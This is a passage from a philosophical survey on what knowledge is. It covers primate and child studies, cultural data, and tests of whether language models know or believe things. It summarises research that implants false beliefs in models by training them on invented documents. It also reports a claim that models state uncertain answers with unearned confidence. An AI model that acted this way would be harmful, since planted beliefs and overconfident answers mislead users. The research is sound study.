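They find a "fault line" at every stage and conclude that language models are not epistemic agents. In one of their examples, someone says "say that again and see what happens". A person in the room hears the threat in the speaker's voice, but a model that has only a transcript may take the words as neutral. Some of this difference comes from the inputs, since a person who read the same transcript could not hear the voice either.

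In their more general argument, Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe text generation as a random walk on a graph. The model gives each possible next token a probability, draws one token, and repeats the process. This procedure does not treat true continuations differently from false ones, so they regard invented facts as its normal product and say that answers are correct when the probabilities happen to match the facts.

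That description leaves out how the model arrives at the probabilities, which depend on all of the preceding text. With 50,000 tokens, the number of possible texts 1,000 tokens long has about 4,700 digits, so no machine could store the probabilities in a table. The network has to compute them, and the description leaves open whether the computation uses anything like a model of the world. A chess program that chose at random among good moves would also be taking a random walk through positions, but it would be odd to call the quality of its play a coincidence.

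Quattrociocchi and colleagues are equally sceptical about connecting language models to search engines, databases and other tools. In their view this makes the system "more convincing rather than more knowing". Tools may have that effect on some users, but they can also make a system's answers depend on the facts in much the way that externalists about knowledge require. Suppose a system looks up a train in the current timetable and would have given a different time if the timetable had been different. Its answer meets that requirement, though whether it knows the time of the train still depends on whether it has beliefs.

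They call the effect on users "Epistemia", in which plausible wording replaces checking and people feel that they know something without having judged it. Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept this warning but reject the comparison behind it. They point out that it compares a person who has a body, a history, and colleagues and institutions that correct her mistakes with a model that lacks the retrieval systems, users and organisations that surround it in practice. Part of the gap comes from this setup. People left to themselves also misread situations, mistake correlations for causes and sound surer than they should. Science is reliable largely because others repeat the experiments and criticise the results.

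Cabitza and Colombo therefore want to assess the whole practice in which people prompt a model, check what it produces and take responsibility for using it. A telescope is indispensable to what astronomers know, even though it does not see as they do. Cabitza and Colombo agree with Quattrociocchi and colleagues that no present system is an epistemic subject comparable to a person, and they place understanding and responsibility with the people and institutions involved. Their proposal is a good guide to when we should rely on a machine's output, but it helps less with whether the machine itself knows anything, because they assume the answer more than they argue for it.

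The assumption would be harder to maintain if machines took over more of the practice. In a laboratory where one program designed the experiments, another checked the statistics and a third tried to refute the conclusions, most of the checking that Cabitza and Colombo value would happen without people. Cabitza and Colombo could still plausibly say that the knowledge belonged to the staff, as long as the staff could follow the work. But if the staff only read the conclusions, they would be like a patient who may know her diagnosis, but only because someone who knows more has told her.

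## Whether the concept of knowledge is peculiar to humans

An animal that knows where the food is may be unable to think about what other animals know. Whether any species besides ours can think about what others know depends partly on how complicated the concept of knowledge is. In *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argued that knowing is a basic mental state and that belief is not a component of it. According to Cognition and Culture's *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?*, he thinks philosophers' long failure to define knowledge as belief plus something else is evidence that the project was a mistake. Williamson accepts that anyone who knows that it is raining also believes it. Similarly, everything red is coloured, but being red is not being coloured plus some further property.

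If the traditional analysis is right, a chimpanzee that thinks its rival knows where a banana is must think the rival has a belief that is true, and not by accident. If Williamson is right, the chimpanzee may only need to connect the rival with a fact about the banana. It could do this without ever having thought of anyone as mistaken, so many more species could have the concept of knowledge.

Nagel (2011), in *Knowledge as a mental state*, supports Williamson with evidence from psychology. Psychologists routinely list knowledge among the mental states, alongside desires and feelings, while most philosophers leave it out. One reason they give is that a mental state should depend only on what is inside the person, whereas knowing that it is raining also depends on the weather. Nagel compares this idea to an illusion in everyday physics. People feel that a falling object moves by some force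 of its own, even though their predictions of its path allow for gravity. Similarly, they judge what someone knows by her relation to her surroundings, such as where she is looking, but feel that this state is wholly inside her.

The order in which minds acquire concepts does not settle what knowledge is. People recognised water long before they had a concept of hydrogen, yet water contains hydrogen. Even if apes and toddlers recognise knowledge before belief, knowledge might still consist partly of belief. But the order does matter for deciding who has the concept of knowledge.

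### Four signs of the concept

Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge before Belief*, collected evidence that thinking about what others know is more basic than thinking about what they believe. They argue that it occurs in more species, appears earlier in childhood and takes adults less time. To show that an ape or infant is thinking about knowledge, and not about something similar such as what another animal can see, they look for four features:

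1. People can think of someone as knowing only what they themselves take to be true.
2. A belief that is true by luck, as in a Gettier case, does not count.
3. Others can know things that the person thinking about them does not. Someone can say that Suzy knows where to buy an Italian newspaper without knowing where to buy one.
4. Knowledge is not tied to one of the senses. People can come to know the same thing by seeing it, hearing it or working it out.

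The concept of belief lacks the first feature, and the concept of seeing lacks the fourth.

### What apes and monkeys expect of others

In an experiment that Juliane Kaminski and colleagues published in 2008, a chimpanzee competed with another for food in closed containers. It had to decide whether to try for the better food, which was risky if its competitor knew where that food was. Phillips and colleagues describe three conditions:

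| What happened | What the competitor had | How often the chimpanzee tried for the better food |
|---|---|---|
| The competitor saw where the food ended up | Knowledge | Less often |
| Someone took the food out and put it back in the competitor's absence | True belief | More often |
| Someone moved the food in the competitor's absence | False belief | More often |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees can tell knowledge from ignorance but do not track beliefs, whether true or false. They treat the second condition as a Gettier case.

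However, most people would probably say that the competitor in the second condition still knows where the food is. Suppose that while a woman is at work, her husband takes the milk out of the fridge, pours some into his tea and puts it back. She still knows that there is milk in the fridge. A chimpanzee with our concept of knowledge or our concept of belief should therefore have treated the second condition like the first. The chimpanzees' choices fit a cruder concept better, namely whether the competitor saw the last thing that happened to the food.

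Researchers often test rhesus monkeys by measuring how long they look at something, on the assumption that they look longer at what they did not expect. In one study, monkeys watched a person see an object go into one of two boxes. They looked longer if she then reached into the empty box, so they apparently expected her to choose correctly. If the object moved to the other box while she was looking away, they looked equally long whichever box she chose, so they seem to have had no particular expectation. Someone who understood that she had a false belief would have expected her to reach into the box where she had seen the object go.

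Other experiments test the remaining features. Rhesus monkeys will steal food from a person who cannot see it, and also from one who cannot hear them coming, so they take account of what the person can hear as well as see. In an experiment on chimpanzees and bonobos, a human competitor could see which of two containers held food, but the apes could not. The containers then changed places in full view of everyone, and the apes preferred the one the competitor reached for. Phillips and colleagues infer that the apes thought the competitor knew something they themselves did not. When the apes had seen that the food was in the other container, they ignored the competitor's reach, so they were not simply following the hand. But an ape might have learned to follow a hand when it has no better information, without thinking about what the person knows.

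Newer evidence from bonobos is also open to a simpler explanation. Townrow and Krupenye found that bonobos pointed to food more often for a person who had not seen where it was than for one who had. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, objects that the apes had learned during training that a person who saw the food placed would give it to them even if they did not point, so they may have pointed less for such a person out of habit.

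### The case that primates also think about beliefs

Some researchers think that Phillips and colleagues underestimate other primates. *Knowledge before belief in non‐human primates* (2026), a rebuttal in the journal *Mind & Language*, argues that the evidence fits better with other primates attributing beliefs than with their not doing so. It also emphasises the benefits of thinking about beliefs and casts doubt on whether this is as demanding as people have supposed. A chimpanzee that could foresee its rival searching in the wrong place, for instance, would have more time to eat.

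Kano and Call (2021), in *Evolutionary foundations of knowledge and belief attribution in nonhuman primates*, had already pointed to studies in which apes and macaques looked towards the place where a person falsely believed an object to be, before the person acted. Phillips and colleagues accepted that such results were some evidence that apes attribute beliefs, but noted that simpler explanations were still under discussion and that apes had failed many other tests.

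If the rebuttal is right, the concept of knowledge may not come before the concept of belief. But that would not make it peculiar to humans, since apes might then have at least a simple form of both concepts. The claim about apes faces a greater threat if their successes require no thought about minds at all, a possibility Dudley and Kovács raise in their commentary on Phillips and colleagues.

*Cognition and Culture* raises a similar worry about an analogy from Phillips and the philosopher Aron Norby, who compare keeping track of what someone else knows to keeping a second map of the world. In their example, Anne puts a banana in a box while Sally is away. Anne can then predict what Sally will do by copying her own map and deleting the banana from the copy. *Cognition and Culture* objects that this only gives Anne a second map, and neither map shows that Sally doesn't know about the banana.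 To think about Sally's mind, Anne must also treat the second map as Sally's.

*Actual Knowledge*, the Phillips group's reply to the commentaries, says that to think of people as knowing something is to think of their minds as related to the actual world. This describes what adults do well. The ape experiments support it less, because an ape could succeed in most of them by noticing who was present when something happened.

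### Which concept children learn first

Even six-month-old babies take account of what other people have seen. If a person keeps reaching for one of two objects, babies expect her to go on preferring it. In a study by Yuyan Luo and Susan Johnson, babies did not expect this if the other object had been out of her sight, presumably because she had not been choosing between the two.

Older children can be tested with questions. In a knowledge test, an experimenter shows a child a toy dog in a drawer and asks whether Polly, who has never looked inside, knows what is there. In a false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it, and most three-year-olds point to the box. In 2004, Henry Wellman and David Liu gave both kinds of test to 75 American children aged three to five. The children passed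 the knowledge test 73% of the time and a false-belief test 59% of the time. Follow-up studies of individual children also found that they passed the knowledge test first.

Antilici argues in *Knowledge First* that these results are compatible with children having the concept of belief first, because young children may understand belief but fail the test for another reason. A three-year-old might take the question about Sally to mean where she will have to look to find her marble. When experimenters asked where she would look *first*, most three-year-olds answered correctly. With other changes that make the task easier, even children of two and a half have passed.

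Antilici also accuses his opponents of using a double standard. Psychologists who think three-year-olds lack the concept of belief usually say that children this age don't yet understand that a mind can represent the world wrongly. By that standard, three-year-olds should also lack the adult concept of knowledge. If the standard is only understanding that people can see the world differently, three-year-olds meet it for belief too. In another of Wellman and Liu's tests, a child guesses where a lost cat is, learns that Linda thinks it is somewhere else, and has to say where Linda will look. The children passed this test 84% of the time, more often than the knowledge test. In China and Iran, however, researchers found that children passed the knowledge test first.

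His third objection is that many of the tests do not distinguish between the two concepts. Polly has no belief about what is in the drawer, so a child who takes "know" to mean "believe" will also give the right answer. The baby study has the same problem, because a person who cannot see an object usually has no belief about it either.

Gettier cases could in principle separate the concepts, and Phillips and colleagues cite studies in which four- to six-year-olds did badly on stories where someone has a true belief without knowledge. But Antilici points out that in one of these studies, five-year-olds did just as badly when the character had watched an object move and clearly knew where it was. This suggests something else about the task confused them.

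Antilici's objections succeed against the claim that children understand knowledge before they have any understanding of belief, but they do not show that belief comes first. He calls for more research on when children acquire a concept of knowledge. Three- to five-year-olds often think that someone who has only felt an object also knows what colour it is. This mistake fits the fourth feature that Phillips and colleagues look for, since the children are not thinking in terms of a particular sense. But adults know that people can't learn a ball's colour by touching it, so the children's early concept is coarser than the adult one.

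### Adults and the two names of Superman

In a 2018 study by Phillips and others, people read about a character who was right about something, ignorant of it or mistaken about it. They then said as fast as they could whether the character "knows" it or, in other trials, "thinks" it. They were faster with "knows", whether the correct answer was yes or no. The same happened in French, although the French word for "think" is more common than the one for "know".

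Phillips and colleagues conclude that people do not work out what someone knows by first working out what she believes. That is probably right, but we can infer little from it about whether the concept of knowledge contains the concept of belief, since people can see that something is a bicycle before they have checked that it has pedals. Evan Westra suggests in another commentary that we should look at why false beliefs are slow to think about, namely that the thinker has to keep two conflicting versions of the world in mind.

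Phillips and colleagues cite a study in which people judged a version of Colin Radford's quiz case, where a student gives the right date but feels that she is guessing. Most said that she knew the date, but only a minority said that she believed it. This is evidence against the idea that people will call something knowledge only if they would also call it belief. But they may have taken "believed" to imply a confidence that the student lacked. If so, the result leaves open whether she had a belief in the philosophers' sense.

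In *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, Rakoczy and Proft (2022) propose that there are two concepts of knowledge. The early one covers what someone has or has not witnessed. The full one also takes account of how the person thinks of it. If Eve sees Clark Kent go into the house, she knows that Clark Kent is inside, but she knows that Superman is inside only if she knows that they are the same man. Children begin to understand such cases at about four, around the time they pass false-belief tests. Rakoczy and Proft therefore predict that other primates will fail tests of such cases. They also predict that adults will be no faster to judge what Eve knows than what she believes when the answer depends on how Eve thinks of the man.

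This proposal explains the evidence from apes and children well. Both seem to keep track of who has witnessed what, and Phillips and colleagues are right that this is a real and useful ability. It has some of the features of our concept of knowledge, but the experiments do not show that any other animal can tell knowledge from a lucky true belief as we do. Humans are not alone in having a concept of knowledge if the simpler concept counts as one, but as far as anyone has shown, only humans have the full concept.

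### Whether the ability is half a billion years old

In *The evolution of knowledge during the Cambrian explosion*, Veit thinks that the ability to track what others know is far older than primates. He dates it to around the start of the Cambrian period, 541 million years ago, when most basic animal body plans appeared. Animals were growing larger and evolving better senses, and predators and prey were in an arms race, so it became important for each to know whether the other had seen it. Veit thinks that when two animals' eyes meet, each infers that the other knows where it is. He also cites the eye-like spots on some butterflies' wings, which make predators think something has seen them.

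Veit calls this picture speculative. The need he describes is ancient, but an animal could meet it with a simple rule, such as fleeing from anything that looks like a pair of eyes. The butterfly's spots are better evidence for such a rule than for a concept, because they deter predators that nobody has seen. A response to eyes alone would also be tied to vision, so it would lack the fourth feature. Veit's argument does show how an interest in other animals' knowledge could begin. An animal that already responded to eyes would have benefited from also responding to sounds, and then from remembering who had been watching.

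### A word in every language

The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard include "know" and "think", but not "believe", in their list of about 65 meanings that all languages share. This is some evidence that people everywhere have a use for a word like "know". It does not show that speakers of all languages distinguish knowledge from luck in the same way.

In *Knowledge is belief*, Bender and Gatewood argue that culture shapes where people draw the line between knowing and believing. Perhaps a quarter of the world's languages require speakers to mark the source of what they say, such as whether they saw it, inferred it or heard it from someone else. Bender and Gatewood therefore think English and French are a poor basis for claims about all humans. They also argue that most of what we call knowledge is belief we have taken from other people. For example, hardly anyone has checked that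 the Earth is round, so we trust those who told us.

Bender and Gatewood are right about English and French, but their claim that knowledge is belief does not follow from our dependence on others. Most accounts of knowledge allow people to learn facts from someone who knows them. They describe knowing and believing as points on a scale of certainty, but people can be as certain of a falsehood as of a truth. Markers of source need not replace the concept of knowledge either. A speaker who has to say whether she saw the fire or heard about it can still regard both as ways of knowing there was a fire.

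Children's development varies more between cultures than the early studies suggested. Speakers of Junín Quechua in Peru have very little vocabulary for mental states, according to Bender and Gatewood, and their children pass false-belief tests significantly later than tests of the difference between how a thing looks and what it is. *Understanding others’ preferences* reports that several studies in Samoa found children who did not attribute false beliefs before adolescence, though another study contradicted this, and that children in Vanuatu and Tonga also began to attribute them late. In these societies it can be improper to speculate about what other people think. This may affect children's answers as much as their understanding, so these studies do not show that anyone grows up without the concept of belief.

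Philosophers have tested the full concept of knowledge by asking people about Gettier cases. In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave students in the United States a story about Bob, whose friend Jill has owned a Buick for years. Bob therefore thinks that Jill drives an American car. He doesn't know that the Buick was stolen and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The researchers asked the students whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

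| Students' background | Number asked | Said that Bob really knows |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 66 | 26% |
| East Asian | 23 | 57% |
| Indian subcontinent | 23 | 61% |

For some years, philosophers cited this as evidence that people from different cultures have different concepts of knowledge. But two of the groups were very small. Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan, and separately Hamid Seyedsayamdost, repeated the test in studies published in 2015 and did not find the difference. Edouard Machery and a large group of colleagues then asked people about Gettier cases in 17 languages at 24 sites in 23 countries, and found broadly the same reluctance to call a lucky true belief knowledge. This is much stronger evidence than the original study and suggests the full concept is widespread among humans. Shared biology could explain this, and so could every human community's need for good informants, which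 is Edward Craig's explanation.

### Language models and the word "know"

Language models might seem to offer a way to test a mind with a history very different from ours. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues gave 24 models 13,000 questions about what is true and what people know or believe. In some, the user stated a belief and then asked whether he held it. The right answer is yes even if the belief is false. GPT-4o answered 98.2% of these questions correctly when the belief was true but 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

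The models did much better when the false belief was someone else's. The newer models in the study averaged 95% on those questions and the older ones 79%, compared with 62.6% and 52.5% when the belief was the user's own. So the newer models could usually distinguish what another person believes from what is true. They may have done worse with users because developers train chatbots to correct users' mistakes, which may lead a model to address whether the belief is true instead of whether the user holds it. Young children make a similar error when they deny that someone "thinks" something because it is false, and Antilici suggests that they too may misunderstand the experimenter's question.

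Suzgun and colleagues also found that most of the models did not reliably treat knowledge as requiring truth. Those models have since been superseded, so the results don't show what current ones can do. Even a perfect score would show only that the concept can be passed on to a machine, because the models learned the word "know" from an enormous amount of human writing. It would provide little evidence about whether machines, or other minds unlike ours, would develop the concept by themselves.

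### What this suggests about aliens

If humans, chimpanzees and rhesus monkeys all keep track of what others know, they probably inherited much of this ability from a common ancestor. The three species are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than three for the claim that intelligent life tends to develop it. They also all live in groups, rely heavily on sight and compete for food, so comparing them cannot show which of these conditions matters.

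Birds are more informative because their last common ancestor with mammals lived more than 300 million years ago. In 2016, Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Cameron Buckner tested ravens, which hide food and steal from each other's stores. The ravens first learned to look through a peephole into the next room. Later, while hiding food, they heard recordings of another raven from that room. They protected their food much as they did when another raven was in view, but only when the peephole was open. No other bird was there, so the ravens cannot have been reacting to another bird's eyes or movements.

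This suggests that the ability to keep track of what others can find out has evolved at least twice. However, ravens resemble primates in the ways that seem most relevant, since they are social, have good eyesight and compete for hidden food. The evidence therefore gives some reason to expect the simpler concept in aliens that live like this, but very little for other aliens. The evidence is even weaker for the full concept, because only one species is known to have it.

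Someone who met such aliens could look for the features that Phillips and colleagues list. Suppose the aliens applied a word to anyone who had seen or heard a storm coming, or had worked out that it was on its way, but not to anyone who had merely guessed correctly. It would then be reasonable to translate the word as "knows". If they also used it for lucky guessers, they might have only a concept of being right.

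## What language models show about each account

Language models have some abilities without others that usually accompany them in people. A model can answer questions about Paris and explain its answers, but it has never seen the city or needed to find its way around it. Researchers can also ask a model the same question a thousand times, read its internal states and retrain it on false information. Nobody can do all this to a person, so models allow unusually direct tests of what each account of knowledge requires.

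### Five definitions and one platypus

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions for a language model. They count a model as believing that Berlin is the capital of Germany if it is much more confident in Berlin than in alternatives such as Hamburg.

| Idea of knowledge | When a model knows a statement |
|---|---|
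| True belief (Crispin Sartwell) | The statement is true, and the model believes it, believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it |
| Justified true belief | The statement is true, the model believes it, and there is a rationale for the belief, such as a source in the training data or a sound chain of reasoning |
| A basic state (Timothy Williamson) | The statement is in the model's store of knowledge |
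| Intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski) | The statement is true, and the model believes it purely because it aims at the truth |
| Belief that works (J. L. Austin) | The model believes the statement, and the relevant things that follow from it are probably true and believed too |

The condition named after Williamson does not match his view, since it does not require truth and he thinks people can know only truths. Fierro and colleagues advise against using it in any case. A model would count as knowing everything it states if its knowledge were defined as whatever it can state.

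Fierro and colleagues then asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, about platypuses. Its answers were that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. The two answers about eggs imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model did not meet Sartwell's definition. But when they asked it to explain step by step, its explanation was that platypuses are warm-blooded, have fur and make milk, and belong to a small group of mammals that lay eggs. They therefore counted it as knowing that platypuses are mammals in the sense of justified true belief. It also met Austin's definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true in nearly every case.

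The model may have failed only because Sartwell's definition is too strict. A zoologist might also say that mammals do not lay eggs, just as people say that birds fly without forgetting about penguins. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, so by this standard people know almost nothing. The model's success on justification is also doubtful, because an explanation it wrote on request may not be what led it to say yes. According to Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, whether a model's written reasoning is valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is correct. A reliabilist would skip both tests and check how often the model is right about which animals are mammals.

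### What philosophers and computer scientists thought in 2024

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. On the two questions about language models, some in each group were undecided or found the question unclear.

| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Can non-human entities know things? | 22% no | 7% no |
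| Do language models know things now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could language models know things in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |
| Should knowledge have a different definition for non-humans? | 33% yes, 30% no | 44% yes, 34% no |

The philosophers and computer scientists generally agreed that non-humans can know things, but the question was deliberately vague, and some people may have been thinking of animals. The philosophers' favourite definition of knowledge was intellectual virtue, which 62% of them and 57% of the computer scientists accepted. It is one of the hardest definitions to test, because there is no agreed way to tell whether a model is aiming at the truth. The groups differed more on true belief, which about half of the computer scientists accepted and about half of the philosophers rejected.

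Fierro and colleagues suggest that such differences over definitions explain why the groups disagreed about language models. Another possible reason is that most of the computer scientists said they understood the models better than the philosophers did. The researchers recruited volunteers, largely through mailing lists, and only about 38 were computer scientists, so each accounts for nearly three percentage points of that group's results. The answers about what models know "now" refer to the models of 2024.

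### Whether a model's answers fit together

Someone who knows the capital of Germany can name it however the question is worded. Older models often failed this test. A model might complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but name Hamburg when the sentence began "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". Millière and Buckner report that Goldstein and Levinstein took such inconsistency as a reason to doubt that models have stable beliefs.

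Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models, some of them much newer. They used 500 cases from each of three subjects: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social-science experiment produced the higher result. They asked the models 16 questions about each case, some for a probability and others for a decision. Several questions described the same decision in different ways. For example, a model might be asked to act if the probability was above one third, or to decide whether to take a bet that wins two points if the event occurs and loses one if it does not. These are the same decision, because this bet, with probability p of winning, is worth taking when 2p − (1 − p) > 0, which means p > 1/3.

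Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For yes-or-no decisions they assumed that

ln[P(yes)/P(no)] = a + b ln[z/(1 − z)], with b > 0.

A higher degree of belief therefore always makes "yes" more likely. The values of a and b determine where the model switches from "no" to "yes" and how sharply. If a model's answers were inconsistent with one another, no single z could predict them.

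For the most capable models, a z estimated from some of the answers predicted the others well, putting 80 to 95% of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose decisions depended more on the wording. They often acted only at higher confidence when the choice was described as a bet, but this effect was largely absent in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. For the best models, the answer to one direct question about the probability predicted decisions over 90% as well as all the other answers together.

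This is good evidence that capable models have beliefs in McCarthy's and Dennett's sense, at least about questions like these. It also answers much of the worry about instability. But it is not yet evidence of knowledge, because a model can be consistent without being accurate. A model that overestimated every patient's risk of kidney disease by the same amount could still be perfectly predictable.

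The study also makes it harder to say who has the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability after each one. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which passage the model had written. Beliefs can therefore differ between two conversations with the same model.

### Confidence and evidence

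A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, and so on for other levels. Calibration is not the same as knowledge, since someone with one lottery ticket in a million can be perfectly calibrated about losing without knowing that she will lose. But calibration would help a model meet one of Craig's requirements for a good informant, that inquirers can recognise when it is worth asking.

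This works only if the model's wording reveals its confidence. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that is 70% confident in each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right, but states every answer flatly. Its calibration is perfect, yet anyone who believes every answer will be wrong 30% of the time. DeVilling blames training in which human raters reward confident, helpful answers over admissions of ignorance. That would be a fault in how the model reports its confidence, and it leaves open whether the 35 correct answers are knowledge.

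An internalist will care more about whether confidence follows the evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models were confident and accurate when given good evidence for an answer, but handled conflicting evidence inconsistently. Irrelevant evidence also made them less confident. These results are a reason to doubt that models weigh evidence well, but not a strong reason to deny that they have evidence, since people make similar mistakes.

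### Facts that a model stores but does not state

Some models seem to have information that they hardly ever put into words. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested three small models on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, the makers of products, the record labels of musicians and the authors of books. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They measured knowledge by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one:

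K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

The score can come from outward signs, such as how likely the model is to write an answer or call it true. It can also come from a probe, a simple program trained to read something from a model's internal states. Here the probe estimated whether an answer was correct. The researchers trained it on other questions, so it could not have learned the answers to these.

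One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same number. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored the possible answers as follows:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
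| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. The model's likelihood of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, so K = 3/8. The probe ranked all eight correctly, so K = 1.

On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best outward sign, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, but the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

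Accounts that define knowledge as information in a physical system can count these facts as knowledge. The case is much stronger than for Flint's orbiting rock, because the probe is a very simple decoder, while only an extremely advanced scientist could read the rock's history. An observer who judges by what the model writes would say that it thinks BMW makes the B58. Craig's inquirers would consider the model a bad informant about buses, regardless of what information it contains.

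There are also reasons to doubt that the model has the relevant belief. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first but gave it a score of only 0.465, meaning that even this answer was estimated to be more likely wrong than right. A model can rank an answer above its rivals without having settled the question. Herrmann and Levinstein, whose work Millière and Buckner describe, say that an internal state counts as belief-like only if it is accurate, coherent, readable in the same way across topics, and used by the model. A fact that never affects what the model writes seems to fail the last condition. In Herrmann and Levinstein's own experiments, some probes that seemed to detect truth did worse than chance when "not" was added to the same statements. Gekhman and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing answers to the same question.

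Other probes can detect where an answer comes from. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) had models complete sentences based on Wikipedia passages. In some passages, they had removed a name that the model could recall on its own, so it had to rely on memory. The other passages contained a name that the model could not recall, so it had to use the text. A probe distinguished the two kinds of answer with a score of up to 0.96 out of 1, while programs given only the wording of the passages scored about 0.65.

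Externalists think knowledge requires the right connection between an answer and its source, and the probe gives evidence of one. For internalists, the model must be able to find its reasons by reflection, and a signal that researchers can read might be as inaccessible to the model as a person's blood acidity is to her. The model would have a much better claim to knowledge on this view if it used the signal to say whether it was remembering something or repeating what it had just read.

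### False facts that behave like beliefs

Researchers can also give a model a belief and test how widely the model applies it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods: stating the claim in the prompt, editing the model's internal numbers directly, and training the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook pages and other documents that treated the claim as true.

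The researchers looked for three signs of belief. A believer should use the claim in related tasks, so they had the model program a smart oven or estimate how much a bakery spends on maintenance. It should also stand by the claim when challenged, so they warned the model that some of its training was false and had another model argue against the claim. Finally, its internal states should represent the claim in the same way as other things it takes to be true.

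Direct editing mostly failed. A model that received the claim in its prompt used it in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged, like someone playing along with a story. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that special training makes such claims more convincing to a model, but the model still gives them up under repeated challenges. Training on the invented documents worked much better. Models trained this way used plausible claims widely, defended them in debate and sometimes tried to persuade the other side.

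The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic science. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used this law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. It is hard to say what this model believed. Slocum and colleagues also trained more demanding probes, which still distinguished most implanted falsehoods from truths, but not the most plausible ones. They point out that this need not mean disbelief, because the probes may have detected quirks in the invented documents.

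The model that treated 450°F as the best temperature for baking cakes is good evidence against the idea that language models only repeat sentences. It used one piece of information for many purposes, which is what Starzak and Newen require of belief. But it did not know that cakes bake best at 450°F, because that claim is false.

The same method could create a real Gettier case. Suppose researchers made up an election result, trained a model on invented news reports of it, and later learned that the election had turned out that way. The model's belief would be true, and the reports would look like excellent evidence. Still, the model would not know who had won, since the same training would have made it believe any other plausible result. Reliabilism explains this well. It also implies that an ordinary model's knowledge depends on the quality of its training text, so it may know a great deal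 about chemistry and much less about subjects where people mostly copy each other's mistakes.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Yildirim and Paul reserved "worldly" knowledge for systems that use a world model. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network can predict part of the world almost perfectly without a world model. They trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems it had not seen.

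Newton explained such orbits with the law

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues gave the network further training to predict this force, and then searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. They found a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve distance at all. A comparison program that received the masses, distances and speeds directly recovered the correct law every time.

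The network had apparently learned many separate shortcuts for predicting orbits. That counts against its having worldly knowledge of gravity, but not against its knowing where the planets will be. Kepler could predict orbits long before Newton discovered the law of gravity, and he surely knew something about them. Some networks can find that law. In earlier work that Vafa and colleagues cite, a different kind of network recovered it from orbits after its designers built in Newton's laws of motion.

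The network Yildirim and Paul cited, which learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, is evidence in the other direction. According to Millière and Buckner, when researchers changed the colour of one square in the network's internal map of the board, it predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. So the network was using the map, which meets a minimal definition of a world model.

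Vafa and colleagues tested other Othello networks differently. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the networks on some of the labels, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to different move sequences that led to the same position. A transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots, scored no better after training on millions of games (0.70, where 1 is perfect) than without that training (0.71). Some other designs improved a lot, one from 0.30 to 0.68. All of them tended to confuse different positions that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers had a network draw the board, it often got pieces wrong but still drew a board with the right legal moves.

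These findings are compatible because a network can keep and use a map of the board that is good enough to find legal moves, yet not rely on the whole board when it learns something new. Ryle's man who could recite the distance to Henley but not use it had a similar limitation. Whether much larger chatbots have world models of anything beyond games is still controversial, and neither study settles it.

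### The argument that chatbots know things

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, begin with ordinary conversation instead of with a model's internal workings. Their argument has three steps:

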